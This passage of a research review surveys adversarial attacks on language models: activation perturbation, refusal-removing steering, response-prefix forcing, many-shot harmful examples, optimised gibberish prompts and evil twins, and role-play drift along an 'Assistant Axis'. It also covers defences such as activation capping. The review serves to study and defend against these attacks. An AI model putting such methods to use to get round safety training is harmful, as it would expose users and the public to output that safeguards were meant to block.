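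These features clearly have some connection with refusal, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra ones caused compliance. The training target was the average activation of prompts that Llama refuses, which presumably includes whatever makes it refuse. Moving other prompts towards that target should produce more refusals even if the extra features had no effect.

A second experiment raises a similar doubt. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors, and trained the features to match those of the clean passages. The share of questions that Llama answered with exactly the right words rose from 49.5 to 58.3 per cent on the passages with errors, but it also rose from 60.0 to 67.9 per cent on the clean ones. If the training had only corrected unusual activations, it should have helped little on clean passages, so much of the improvement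 probably came from some more general effect.

Both experiments changed the model's weights, which can affect many things besides the features being studied. To find out whether a particular activation causes a failure, researchers need to change that activation while keeping the prompt and weights the same.

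## Experiments that change activations along chosen directions

Researchers change an activation directly by running an open model up to some layer, adding a vector to the residual stream or replacing its value, and then running the remaining layers. Any difference in the output comes from that change.

The effect of adding a vector to an activation depends heavily on whether the vector is random or chosen, as with the pixel changes that Goodfellow and colleagues studied. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector must typically be about 64 times as long as one chosen to point in a particular direction to move the activation equally far along that direction.

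### Stable regions between ordinary activations

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, examined what happens between the activations of two ordinary prompts. They recorded the activations A and B at the last token of each prompt, just after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again with its last activation replaced by

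A + α(B − A),

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the model's final activation moved from its original value.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very". Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, predicts "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. As α rose, the output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, where small changes to an activation have little effect on the output, and that the output changes sharply at their boundaries.

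For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in one region. But their graphs show each change as a share of the total change for that pair, so a straight line shows that the change was evenly spread but not how large it was.

They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Models with random weights showed almost no jump. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma. When they changed the activation after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

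Presumably, few of the activations halfway between two prompts occur in normal use, yet the model mostly behaved as it did on one prompt or the other. This is some evidence against the idea that behaviour becomes erratic as soon as an activation is unfamiliar. But it covers only straight lines between ordinary activations, and an attacker can push in any direction. The jump near the middle of a line doesn't show how close the nearest boundary is, just as the distance between random points on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres was a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error.

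### How much output one vector can control

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much text an attacker can dictate by freely choosing changes to a model's activations. The experiment tests the hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because the attacker controls many more input dimensions than the output has.

An attacker trying to fool an image classifier can adjust about 150,000 numbers in even a small colour image, while a choice among 1,000 labels carries only about ten bits. With so many dimensions and so few labels, almost every image can have a region of every other label nearby. If there were far more labels than dimensions, most regions could not be neighbours, and an attacker who wanted one particular label would usually have to change the input more to reach it.

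Language models are useful for testing this because experimenters can vary both the number of input dimensions an attacker controls and the number of possible outputs. Controlling the vectors at more positions adds input dimensions, and trying to dictate a longer continuation adds possible outputs, since a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^t continuations of t tokens.

Fort started with a context of random tokens, looked up their embeddings and added a perturbation to the first few. An optimiser adjusted the perturbation for 300 steps to make a target string of random tokens the model's most probable continuation. Fort repeated this for targets of different lengths and recorded the length at which the success rate fell to 50 per cent. The results roughly followed the law

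t_max = κ f a / n.

Here t_max is that target length in tokens, a is the number of positions whose vectors the attacker can change, and f is the fraction of the entries in each of those vectors the attacker can change. The same perturbation must work on n different contexts, each with its own target. The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled vector can determine, and it has to be measured for each model.

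For Pythia-1.4B, κ is about 128. An attacker who controls half the entries of two vectors and needs one perturbation to work on four contexts should therefore be able to dictate 128 × 0.5 × 2 / 4 = 32 tokens for each context. Fort tested twelve combinations of a, f and n on this model, and the results fell close to a single line.

The perturbed vector can control text that isn't next to it. In Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens in between made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector could still determine about eight output tokens, compared with 24 when the text was close by.

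The hypothesis also predicts how κ should vary between models. If an embedding has d entries of p bits each, the attacker controls dp bits per vector. An output token carries log₂V bits. Fort defines χ, the attack resistance, as the number of input bits needed to fix one output bit, so that

κ = dp / (χ log₂V).

Each activation vector in Pythia-70M has 512 entries of 16 bits, and the model's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens. One vector therefore has 8,192 bits and one token has 15.6. If every input bit fixed one output bit, the attacker could dictate 8,192 / 15.6, or about 525 tokens. The measured κ was 24.2, so χ is 525 / 24.2, or 21.7.

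(Fort's paper gives the number of possible vectors of this size as 2²⁰⁴⁸. The correct figure is (2¹⁶)⁵¹², or 2⁸¹⁹². The equation uses the right number of bits, so the slip doesn't affect the results.)

| Model | Entries per vector (d) | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
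| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Since χ is calculated from κ, the theory can be tested only by checking whether χ is the same for different models. Within the Pythia family, χ stays between 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows fortyfold, which Fort finds surprisingly constant. The other models fit less well. Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have equal vector lengths and vocabularies, yet one vector controls nearly twice as many tokens in Phi-1.5. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ. Vector length clearly matters, but something else, probably training, matters too.

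There is also a simpler reason to expect a linear law. A model that always picks its most probable token gives the same output for the same input, so an attacker with b bits of choice can produce at most 2^b different continuations. Dictating any string of t random tokens from a vocabulary of size V therefore takes at least t log₂V bits. The number of bits available grows in proportion to the number of vectors the attacker controls, and so does the limit on the string's length, whatever makes networks vulnerable. This makes the linear results better evidence about how much information a vector can carry into a model than about why attacks succeed.

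Most attackers also need much less control over the output than Fort's attacks aimed for. Many different responses would satisfy someone trying to get a model to comply with a forbidden request, and none has to contain a hundred random tokens chosen in advance, so a model could resist exact control over long outputs and still be easy to misuse.

### The same experiment with tokens

If bits are what matter, an attacker who can only swap tokens should be much weaker, because choosing one token from the vocabulary provides 15.6 bits instead of 8,192. For Pythia-70M, the theory predicts that each input token controls

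24.2 × 15.6 / 8,192 ≈ 0.046

output tokens, so the attacker would need about 22 input tokens to dictate one.

To test this, Fort replaced tokens at the start of a 40-token random context. At each position in order, Fort tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that made the target most likely. At the 50 per cent success level, forcing one output token took 11.7 replacements, forcing two took 16.7 and forcing four took 33.4. That is 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120 output tokens per input token, or roughly two to two and a half times the prediction.

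That is a good match for such a simple theory, given that the number of bits differed by a factor of more than 500. Fort suggests that the remaining gap arises because the model was trained to respond to tokens, not to arbitrary vectors, which makes tokens more efficient per bit. He also suspects that the model doesn't use all 16 bits in each entry. If only about six bits mattered, the two rates would agree, but allowing the number of useful bits to vary makes the theory easier to fit and harder to refute.

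The search considered each position only once, so a better search might need fewer tokens and widen the gap. The comparison also used only one model, which has 70 million parameters.

### The missing limit on size

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how far each pixel may move, because it is surprising that tiny changes are enough to alter the classification. Fort set no such limit and listed size-limited perturbations as future work. The optimiser could change each entry of the perturbation by roughly 0.1 per step, or up to about 30 over the 300 steps.

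An unlimited perturbation can turn a vector into any other vector. Fort's experiment therefore shows that some input vectors can control a hundred tokens. It doesn't show that these vectors lie close to the embeddings of ordinary text, as they would have to in a direct analogue of adversarial images. The results are compatible with stable regions around ordinary activations, because the optimiser could move the vectors outside those regions.

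In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed a new vector in front of a text, instead of perturbing existing activations, and trained only that vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. They allowed up to 5,000 optimisation steps and counted a text length as achieved if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of the tokens correctly.

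With one vector, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced passages of 1,568 tokens from books. It did about as well on fan fiction published after its release, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. With randomly chosen words it reproduced only 792 tokens, because it can't predict them from context as it partly can with books. The vector's capacity, measured as the reduction in the model's total cross-entropy on the text, was similar in both cases, at about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. That is around seven per cent of the 65,536 bits in a vector of 4,096 entries.

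The number of tokens the model could reproduce also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts. With sixteen vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 for one vector.

The results fit the rest of Fort's theory less well. Among five models whose vectors all have 2,048 entries, the longest random text generated from one vector ranged from 116 tokens for OPT-1.3B to 382 for Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B. The older models tended to do worse. Pythia-2.8B did no better than Pythia-1.4B on natural text and about equally well on random words, which matches the dip in Fort's table. The number of dimensions thus limits how much control is possible, while training affects how much of that capacity a model can use.

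Kuratov and colleagues also trained several vectors for each of a set of 64-token passages, starting from different random points. Two vectors for the same passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. When the researchers moved along a straight line between two vectors for the same passage, errors always appeared on the way. Janiak and colleagues, in contrast, found two flat stretches between ordinary activations. This difference doesn't show that the model is less stable around trained vectors than around ordinary ones, because reproducing 64 tokens exactly is a much stricter test than keeping one output nearly the same, and the two experiments changed different layers.

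### Activations that no prompt produces

An attacker who types text cannot use any of these trained vectors directly. At the input of Pythia-70M, each position can hold only 50,304 of the 2⁸¹⁹² vectors that could be stored there. After the first layer, the activation at a position also depends on the earlier tokens, so text can produce more vectors. But there are only about 2³¹² strings of 20 tokens, so they can produce at most about one in 2⁷⁸⁸⁰ of the vectors that could be stored at the last position.

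This count doesn't rule out that prompts of more than 525 tokens could reach most of the possible vectors, because there are more such prompts than vectors. Nothing suggests that they do, since the activations for ordinary text seem to vary in far fewer dimensions than the space has.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it processes and generates text. Researchers commonly compute this vector by taking the average activation on prompts that show some behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that don't (*One Token Can Be Enough*, 2026). In many chat models, refusal depends heavily on a few such directions, so steering along them can make a model answer requests it would otherwise decline.

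Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt produces. They treat activations as exact real numbers and assume randomly initialized weights and a finite amount of training. Prompts of limited length produce only finitely many points in latent space, and steering has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them. Even if someone designs a steering vector to match a prompt's activation at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

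The theorem concerns only exact equality. A prompt whose activation differs from a steered one by a billionth would not count as a match, although it would very likely produce the same output. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, and the theorem doesn't cover the rounding of stored numbers.

Their experiments do measure distance. For each position in a prompt, they tried every token in the vocabulary, looking for one that reproduced a recorded activation. This search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. The nearest tokens to the steered activations usually spelt out the original prompt, and the model responded to it normally. But the search covered only prompts of the same length, and the tests used ten prompts per steering vector on models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

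They next tried longer prompts, which showed the model up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples the model often stopped refusing, yet its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Steering and prompting led to a similar outcome through different internal states. So even if no prompt can produce a steered activation, a prompt may still produce the behaviour that steering revealed.

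How often this happens depends on the model. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with forcing the response to begin with the word "Here". They tested 572 harmful requests and judged compliance by searching the responses for set phrases. In six ordinary chat models, forcing the first word succeeded on between 77 and nearly 100 per cent of requests, and steering on 98 per cent or more. A version of Llama 3 8B hardened by latent adversarial training, which exposes a model to harmful changes to its activations, complied with none of the requests when its first word was forced, but with 91 per cent under steering.

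Success at changing activations can therefore greatly overstate what someone can do by typing text, as it did for the hardened model. For the ordinary models, it gave a reasonable indication of what text could do, although forcing the first word of a response requires more access than many chat services allow.

### Images, retrieved vectors and latent reasoning

Some systems accept inputs that are not tokens. Fort points to models that turn an image into vectors and insert them among the embeddings of a prompt, and to retrieval systems that add stored documents as vectors instead of text. Someone who controls the vectors in such a retrieval system has nearly the access that Fort assumed. Someone who supplies an image has less access, because the part of the model that processes images still produces the vectors. But pixel values can change in small steps, so an attacker can use the gradient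 methods that work on image classifiers.

Latent reasoning models remove a different restriction, which is that ordinary reasoning models have to write out their intermediate steps as tokens. This conversion removes small differences between vectors. A latent reasoning model instead passes a few vectors from one step to the next, although the user still can't set them directly.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested eight latent reasoning models by changing their inputs. For the five that work on text, they used a token search to find short prefixes that led to wrong answers. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, these five models scored between 24 and 56 per cent normally and below 5 per cent with five-token prefixes. Two ordinary reasoning models had smaller drops, from 41 to 25 per cent and from 77 to 61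 per cent.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the latent vectors caused the errors by swapping the vectors between runs while keeping the question the same. One model, CoLaR, answered 27 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, but only 1 per cent when given the vectors from the attacked version of each question. On the attacked questions, restoring the original vectors raised its score from zero to 25 per cent. These results show that the attack reduced CoLaR's accuracy by changing its latent vectors.

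The same swap had almost no effect on another model, RoT, whose score on ordinary questions fell from 24.3 to 23.7 per cent. On attacked questions, giving it the original vectors raised its score only from 0.7 to 1 per cent. The attack evidently changed RoT's answers through something other than its latent reasoning.

The difference between random and chosen changes was clearest in the three image models. Chen and colleagues limited the chosen changes to 4/255 of each pixel's full range. On a visual search test, a model called LVR answered 72 per cent of questions correctly on clean images, and 64 per cent correctly under all 50 random perturbations of each image. With chosen changes, its score fell to 0.3 per cent. Unlike Fort's experiment, this one shows that a small chosen change is enough to make a model fail.

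Latent reasoning probably did not cause that result. Replacing LVR's latent vectors with zeros left its accuracy on clean images at 72 per cent, so the vectors seem to have done little. The attack targeted the model's top answer just before latent reasoning began. The ordinary reasoning model on which LVR is based was also vulnerable, and its accuracy fell from 42 to 9 per cent under attack.

Chen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because it gives a model more chances to correct an early mistake. This may be true, but the models also differ in their training. All of them are small by current standards, so the gap may be a different size in larger models.

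### Drift during ordinary conversation

Ordinary inputs can move a model's activations along a direction that affects its behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that distinguishes a chat model's usual manner from the other characters it can play, and measured how conversations move the model along it.

The Assistant Axis is a direction computed from a model's activations, in this case those of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model was instructed to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and answered 240 questions in each role. Another language model checked whether the responses were in character. The axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself, minus the average over the roles it fully adopted. It points in much the same direction as the main difference among the roles, which runs from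 fantastical characters to analysts and reviewers.

When Lu and colleagues shifted the models' activations along this direction, away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to describe themselves as people with a birthplace and a career, or as other invented characters. Larger shifts often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Shifting the activations towards the assistant end made jailbreaks that rely on role-play much less successful.

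Lu and colleagues then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subject areas, without steering. Other language models played the users, and a person checked that the transcripts seemed natural. All three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The most recent user message predicted the model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous turn, which suggests that the "drift" is not mainly a slow build-up. The model stayed near the assistant end when users asked for checklists or technical explanations, and moved away when they made emotional disclosures or demanded that it describe its inner experience. Earlier turns may still matter indirectly, because the user's messages depend on what came before.

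These messages are fluent and the kind people could easily send, so the direction can't be measuring how strange the text is. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards one region of the space of characters but doesn't hold it there firmly. They didn't compare the conversations with the models' post-training data, so they can't tell whether drift occurs because that data contained few such conversations.

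Moving away from the assistant end made harmful answers more likely, though not inevitable. Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role in the first turn and gave it a harmful request in the second. The model's position after the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, which accounts for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The role also mattered a great deal. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Activations near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

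The strongest evidence that position on the axis contributes to harm comes from a method they call activation capping. If h is an activation, v the direction of the axis and τ a chosen minimum, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along the axis. If v has length one, τ is 5 and the component is 3, the method adds 2v. If the component is already 5 or more, it does nothing. Lu and colleagues set τ at about the average value for ordinary assistant responses and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

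The cap reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some rose slightly. Capping doesn't change the weights, unlike the training that Suresh and colleagues used to reduce jailbreaks, so the improvement must come from the change to the activations. Probably no prompt would produce exactly the capped activations, yet the models still worked normally. The harmful responses that remained suggest that many jailbreaks don't depend on moving the model away from the assistant end.

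## Experiments that search for token strings with a chosen effect

Researchers search for optimised prompts to find out how far an attacker who can only type text can steer a model. They start with a string, try replacing its tokens, and keep the replacements that make the target output more likely. With an open model, they can also calculate how small changes to each embedding affect the target's probability, which helps them choose which tokens to try. The resulting prompts usually look like gibberish.

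### Which outputs a short prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrow an idea from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control. They fix a passage x₀ and let someone place up to k tokens, u, in front of it. The reachable set is then

R_k(x₀) = {y : the model outputs y after reading u and x₀, for some u of at most k tokens},

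assuming the model always picks its most probable token. An earlier analysis by Soatto and colleagues had considered only meaningful sentences, on the grounds that nobody can predict the reachable set of a model fed gibberish. Bhargava and colleagues allowed any string and explored the set by searching.

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Adding ten tokens or fewer could make the true next token the model's first choice over 97 per cent of the time. A model often ranks the true next token highly anyway, which makes this result less impressive. The same method was tried on the 75 tokens that each model considered most likely to come next, and it could make them the first choice at least 85 per cent of the time.

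A harder test used targets spread evenly across the whole ranking, from the most likely token to the least likely. Falcon-7b, an open model, produced only 46 per cent of these targets with ten added tokens. But some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four added tokens or fewer, and among the targets reached, the original rank made little difference to how many added tokens were needed. A token that is unlikely after ordinary text may therefore become likely when someone deliberately chooses the text before it.

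The 46 per cent is close to Fort's result with Pythia-70M, where it took 11.7 replacements to force one random token half the time. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the models, the search methods and the surrounding text all differed.

A search can show that an output is reachable, but a failed search doesn't show that it is unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues therefore also prove a limit for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of vectors from the fixed passage and vectors from the added tokens. Let c be the part of the passage's own contribution that is at right angles to the desired output. No k added tokens can produce that output if

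‖c‖ > kγ,

where γ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the greatest length an added token's vector can have. The limit rises in proportion to k, so longer prompts rule out fewer outputs. However, the theorem concerns one exact output vector of one layer. To get a particular token from a whole model, an attacker only has to make it outrank the others, and many different vectors would do that.

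### Gibberish that produces whole sentences

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) tried the harder task of making a chat model write a given sentence word for word in response to 20 tokens of gibberish. They used 800 target sentences, 200 each from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of toxic sentences. They tested two sizes of Meta's LLaMA2-Chat and two of Vicuna, a LLaMA model further trained on conversations shared by ChatGPT users.

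| Target sentences | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences | 81% | 77% | 55% | 42% |
| Wikipedia | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| News headlines | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| Company emails | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |

The search succeeded much more often with short targets. For sentences of up to ten tokens, the success rate was 91 per cent with Vicuna-7B and 71 per cent with LLaMA2-7B. For sentences longer than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20 and 10 per cent respectively. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens also raised the success rate on the Wikipedia sentences from 40 to 67 per cent for LLaMA2-7B.

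Some of the failed prompts produced text close to the target. One target described a music album by a Russian pop group, and the prompt made Vicuna-7B describe an album with the same title by a different Russian band. Exact-match scoring counts this as a complete failure, so it understates the prompts' influence.

### A rough check against the bit count

If bits are what limit an attacker, we can estimate how long these sentences could be. Fort's small model needed about eight attack tokens for each random output token, and a random token from its vocabulary carries 15.6 bits. At that rate, 20 attack tokens control

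(20 / 8) × 15.6 ≈ 39 bits.

Ordinary text carries roughly 4 bits per token, so 39 bits should be enough to determine about ten tokens of it half the time. In both 7-billion-parameter models, the success rate fell below 50 per cent at a length between about 10 and 22 tokens. The estimate is a little low but the right order of magnitude.

The same budget allows only two or three random tokens. Cherepanova and Zou succeeded with fewer than 3 per cent of random target strings of various lengths, which is consistent with this limit if most of the strings were longer than two or three tokens.

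They also tried to extract facts about Harry Potter from a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The search succeeded for 36 per cent of 60 statements, compared with 66 per cent for the original model. The training appears to have raised the statements' average surprise from 4.6 to 6.2 bits per token. (Cherepanova and Zou report 3.19 and 4.28 and label them perplexities, but they appear to be natural logarithms, since other figures under the same label are below 1, which is impossible for a perplexity.) The budget therefore covers about six tokens instead of eight or nine, which is consistent with the lower success rate.

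Other results fit less well. The email dataset had high perplexity and its sentences were the hardest to produce, as expected, but there was no clear relation between perplexity and success across individual sentences. Vicuna and LLaMA2 have vocabularies of the same size, so a 20-token prompt carries the same number of bits in each, yet Vicuna was much easier to control. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that Vicuna's training for helpfulness made it more responsive to strange input. The bit count gives a rough idea of how much text a prompt can make a model produce, but it doesn't account for the differences between models.

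Hitting a 39-bit target by blind guessing would take roughly 2³⁹ attempts, or half a trillion. Each of Cherepanova and Zou's searches tried at most about five million strings. A search can beat guessing by this much only if strings that differ by one token tend to have related effects. This kind of search would fail on a cryptographic hash function, where changing one character gives no clue about what the next change will do. The models' responses are therefore orderly enough to guide a search, even among gibberish strings.

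### Safety training and gibberish

In all four models, toxic sentences were the easiest to produce. Cherepanova and Zou infer that alignment, the training that teaches a model to avoid harmful output, may not extend to off-distribution prompts.

The success rates alone are weak evidence for this. Cherepanova and Zou found that the toxic sentences had some of the lowest perplexities, so they should have been easy targets for any model. A fairer test would match the toxic and harmless sentences for length and perplexity, or attack the same model before and after post-training.

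Another of their measurements supports the inference better. They also asked the models in plain English to repeat each target. In both LLaMA2 models, toxic sentences were the least probable of the four kinds after these requests, as one would expect after safety training, but the most probable after successful gibberish prompts. Whatever made the models less likely to repeat toxic text when asked in plain English had little effect when the prompt was a string that the search had found.

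Those strings were highly selected, though. When Cherepanova and Zou gave the models random tokens, the models usually replied that the question made no sense. This sensible response, presumably learned in post-training, carried over to gibberish that nobody had optimised. The experiment therefore shows that safety training failed on strings found by a search, but not that it fails off-distribution in general. Safety training can also fail without gibberish, as it does with fluent jailbreaks.

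### Garbled versions of ordinary requests

Since the models respond to these strings with coherent sentences, the strings may not be meaningless to them. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took readable requests and searched for garbled prompts with the same effect, which they call evil twins. For each request p*, they generated 100 responses with Vicuna-7B and then looked for another prompt p that made those responses as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference as

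d(p*, p) = (1/n) Σ [log P(rᵢ | p*) − log P(rᵢ | p)],

where r₁ to r_n are the responses. This is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if the two prompts have identical effects.

For the request "Describe the star formation process", the twin scored 4.4, so a typical response was about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original. GPT-4's guess at the request, based on the responses, was "What leads to the creation of new stars?" This scored 16.3, which corresponds to a factor of about 12 million. By this measure, the gibberish twin was much closer to the original than GPT-4's sensible paraphrase was. But the measure depends on the exact wording of the responses, and the search optimised it directly, which GPT-4 couldn't do.

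The search also worked better when it started from readable text. Its result beat GPT-4's paraphrase for 92 per cent of requests when it started from that paraphrase, but for only 54 per cent when it started from arbitrary tokens. The twins often keep important words from the original prompts too. For example, the twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil". Because these prompts partly derive from readable ones, they are poor evidence about gibberish in general.

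### Which tokens matter

The prompts that Cherepanova and Zou found were less obviously related to their targets. On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also occurred in the target sentence, and sharing more tokens with the target didn't make a prompt more likely to succeed. But prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained tokens such as "wiki", which never appeared in the targets. The search had evidently found associations that the models learned from their training data.

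Cherepanova and Zou also looked for statistical structure in the prompts. The prompts' perplexity was as high as that of random strings. Their conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each token is given the one before it, was 13.08, compared with 13.35 for random strings and 12.06 for natural prompts. This suggests slightly more order than in random strings. But 800 prompts of 20 tokens contain only 16,000 tokens, too few to estimate how often each pair of tokens occurs with a vocabulary of 32,000.

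A more direct method is to remove or replace tokens and see how the output changes. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, did this with ten-token prompts that made a model reproduce a given continuation exactly. Their main results come from 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B, and they found similar patterns in five other models.

About a fifth of the tokens in the prompts could be deleted without changing the output. They are probably there only because the search had to fill ten positions. The last token was almost always essential and usually led naturally into the output. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in the Pile, the model's training corpus, but the pair formed by the last prompt token and the first output token was about as common there as pairs in ordinary text.

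Some of the other tokens were keywords that only a few tokens of similar meaning could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The rest were fillers, which had to be present but could be almost anything. Changing a keyword sometimes had a sensible effect. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. But this was only a tendency. When a replacement changed a single word of the output, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for the token it replaced.

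Optimised prompts are also fragile. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing or replacing one token at random broke more than 70 per cent of their successful prompts (their summary says that the success rate fell below 20 per cent). Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 substitutes for each token in their prompts. For 76 per cent of the tokens, at least one substitute left the output unchanged, but the average was only about 300 of the 10,000. A single random replacement would therefore usually change the output in their experiment too.

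Removing all the punctuation disabled 97 per cent of the LLaMA2 prompts, and Cherepanova and Zou propose this as a simple defence. The effect may have little to do with punctuation itself, because the prompts contained a lot of it and removing or replacing any two tokens disabled more than 90 per cent of them.

Ordinary prompts behave in some of the same ways. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61 per cent of the tokens in natural passages without changing the model's continuation. The last token was again the most important. After this trimming, shuffling the remaining tokens disrupted the continuation about as much as it did for gibberish prompts. The natural passages were about four times as long as the optimised prompts, so they had more tokens to spare. Gibberish prompts may therefore be fragile largely because they pack the necessary cues into a few tokens, with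 little redundancy.

Melamed and colleagues found that sensitivity to word order depends on the model. In the Pythia models, shuffling changed the effect of nearly every natural prompt more than that of its twin. In Mistral 7B, the twins were usually more sensitive, and in Vicuna there was no clear difference.

### Unusual activations and ordinary outputs

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) report in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that optimised prompts also produce unusual activations. They made evil twins for 17 open models and trained simple classifiers to tell the twins from the original prompts. The classifiers were highly accurate even when they used only a few entries of the last token's activation. Yet the twins and the original prompts led to similar outputs, so an input can have unusual activations without causing unusual behaviour.

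They expected the twins to depend more than the original prompts on the entries that distinguished the two. To test this, they set those entries to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. In most layers, the change was about as large for the original prompts as for the twins. The entries evidently affected the output, but there was no sign that the twins worked through a separate mechanism.

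One puzzling result of theirs is that the same kind of classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from randomly generated ones. By contrast, Cherepanova and Zou plotted activations from LLaMA2-7B in two dimensions and saw separate clusters for natural, random and optimised prompts. The two studies used different models and methods, and either result could depend on how the researchers made their random prompts.

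Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) propose in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* that an optimised string acts like a vector in the region of latent space that represents the text it elicits. They took strings that make GPT-2 write about particular subjects, averaged each string's final-layer activations, and compared the averages with those for ordinary sentences. The strings lay closest to sentences on the subject they were meant to elicit.

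For two of the three subjects, vaccination and the shape of the Earth, the strings were close to sentences on both sides of the question. The model's output also took both sides. For example, a string optimised to produce claims that the Earth is flat sometimes produced the opposite. The strings' positions therefore seem to reflect their topic more than the view they were optimised to produce.

The evidence is thin, because it covers only three subjects and the strings contained readable words related to them. The researchers also relied on UMAP, which reduces vectors to fewer dimensions and can distort the distances between groups. Their idea fits the finding that keywords matter, but a simpler explanation is that strings containing words about vaccination produce activations similar to those of other text about vaccination.

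### Transfer between models

Strings found using one model often have the same effect on others, which would not be expected if models' responses to gibberish were arbitrary. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins made with Vicuna-7B to other models and asked GPT-4 to rate how well each response answered the original request. Vicuna-7B's own responses got the top rating for 71 of the twins, compared with 75 for Google's Gemini Pro, 62 for GPT-4 and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku.

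The searches for these twins had started from a readable paraphrase, so leftover words could explain much of the transfer. A model that sees "aerate soil" among other fragments may well explain how to aerate soil. The experiment did not compare the twins with the leftover words alone. Melamed and colleagues also tested transfer between Pythia models of different sizes, using searches that started from arbitrary tokens. Prompts from larger models worked well on smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was worse. The Pythia models all learned from the same data in the same order, so we should expect some transfer between them.

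Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, included a comparison that helps with the problem of leftover words. They shuffled the words of a passage, inserted special characters, and then searched for token changes that made Mistral 7B and Vicuna-7B more likely to reconstruct the original. They then asked various models ordinary questions about the resulting strings. Some passages described invented entities, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple mathematics problems.

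| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: optimised | Mathematics: original | Mathematics: shuffled | Mathematics: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
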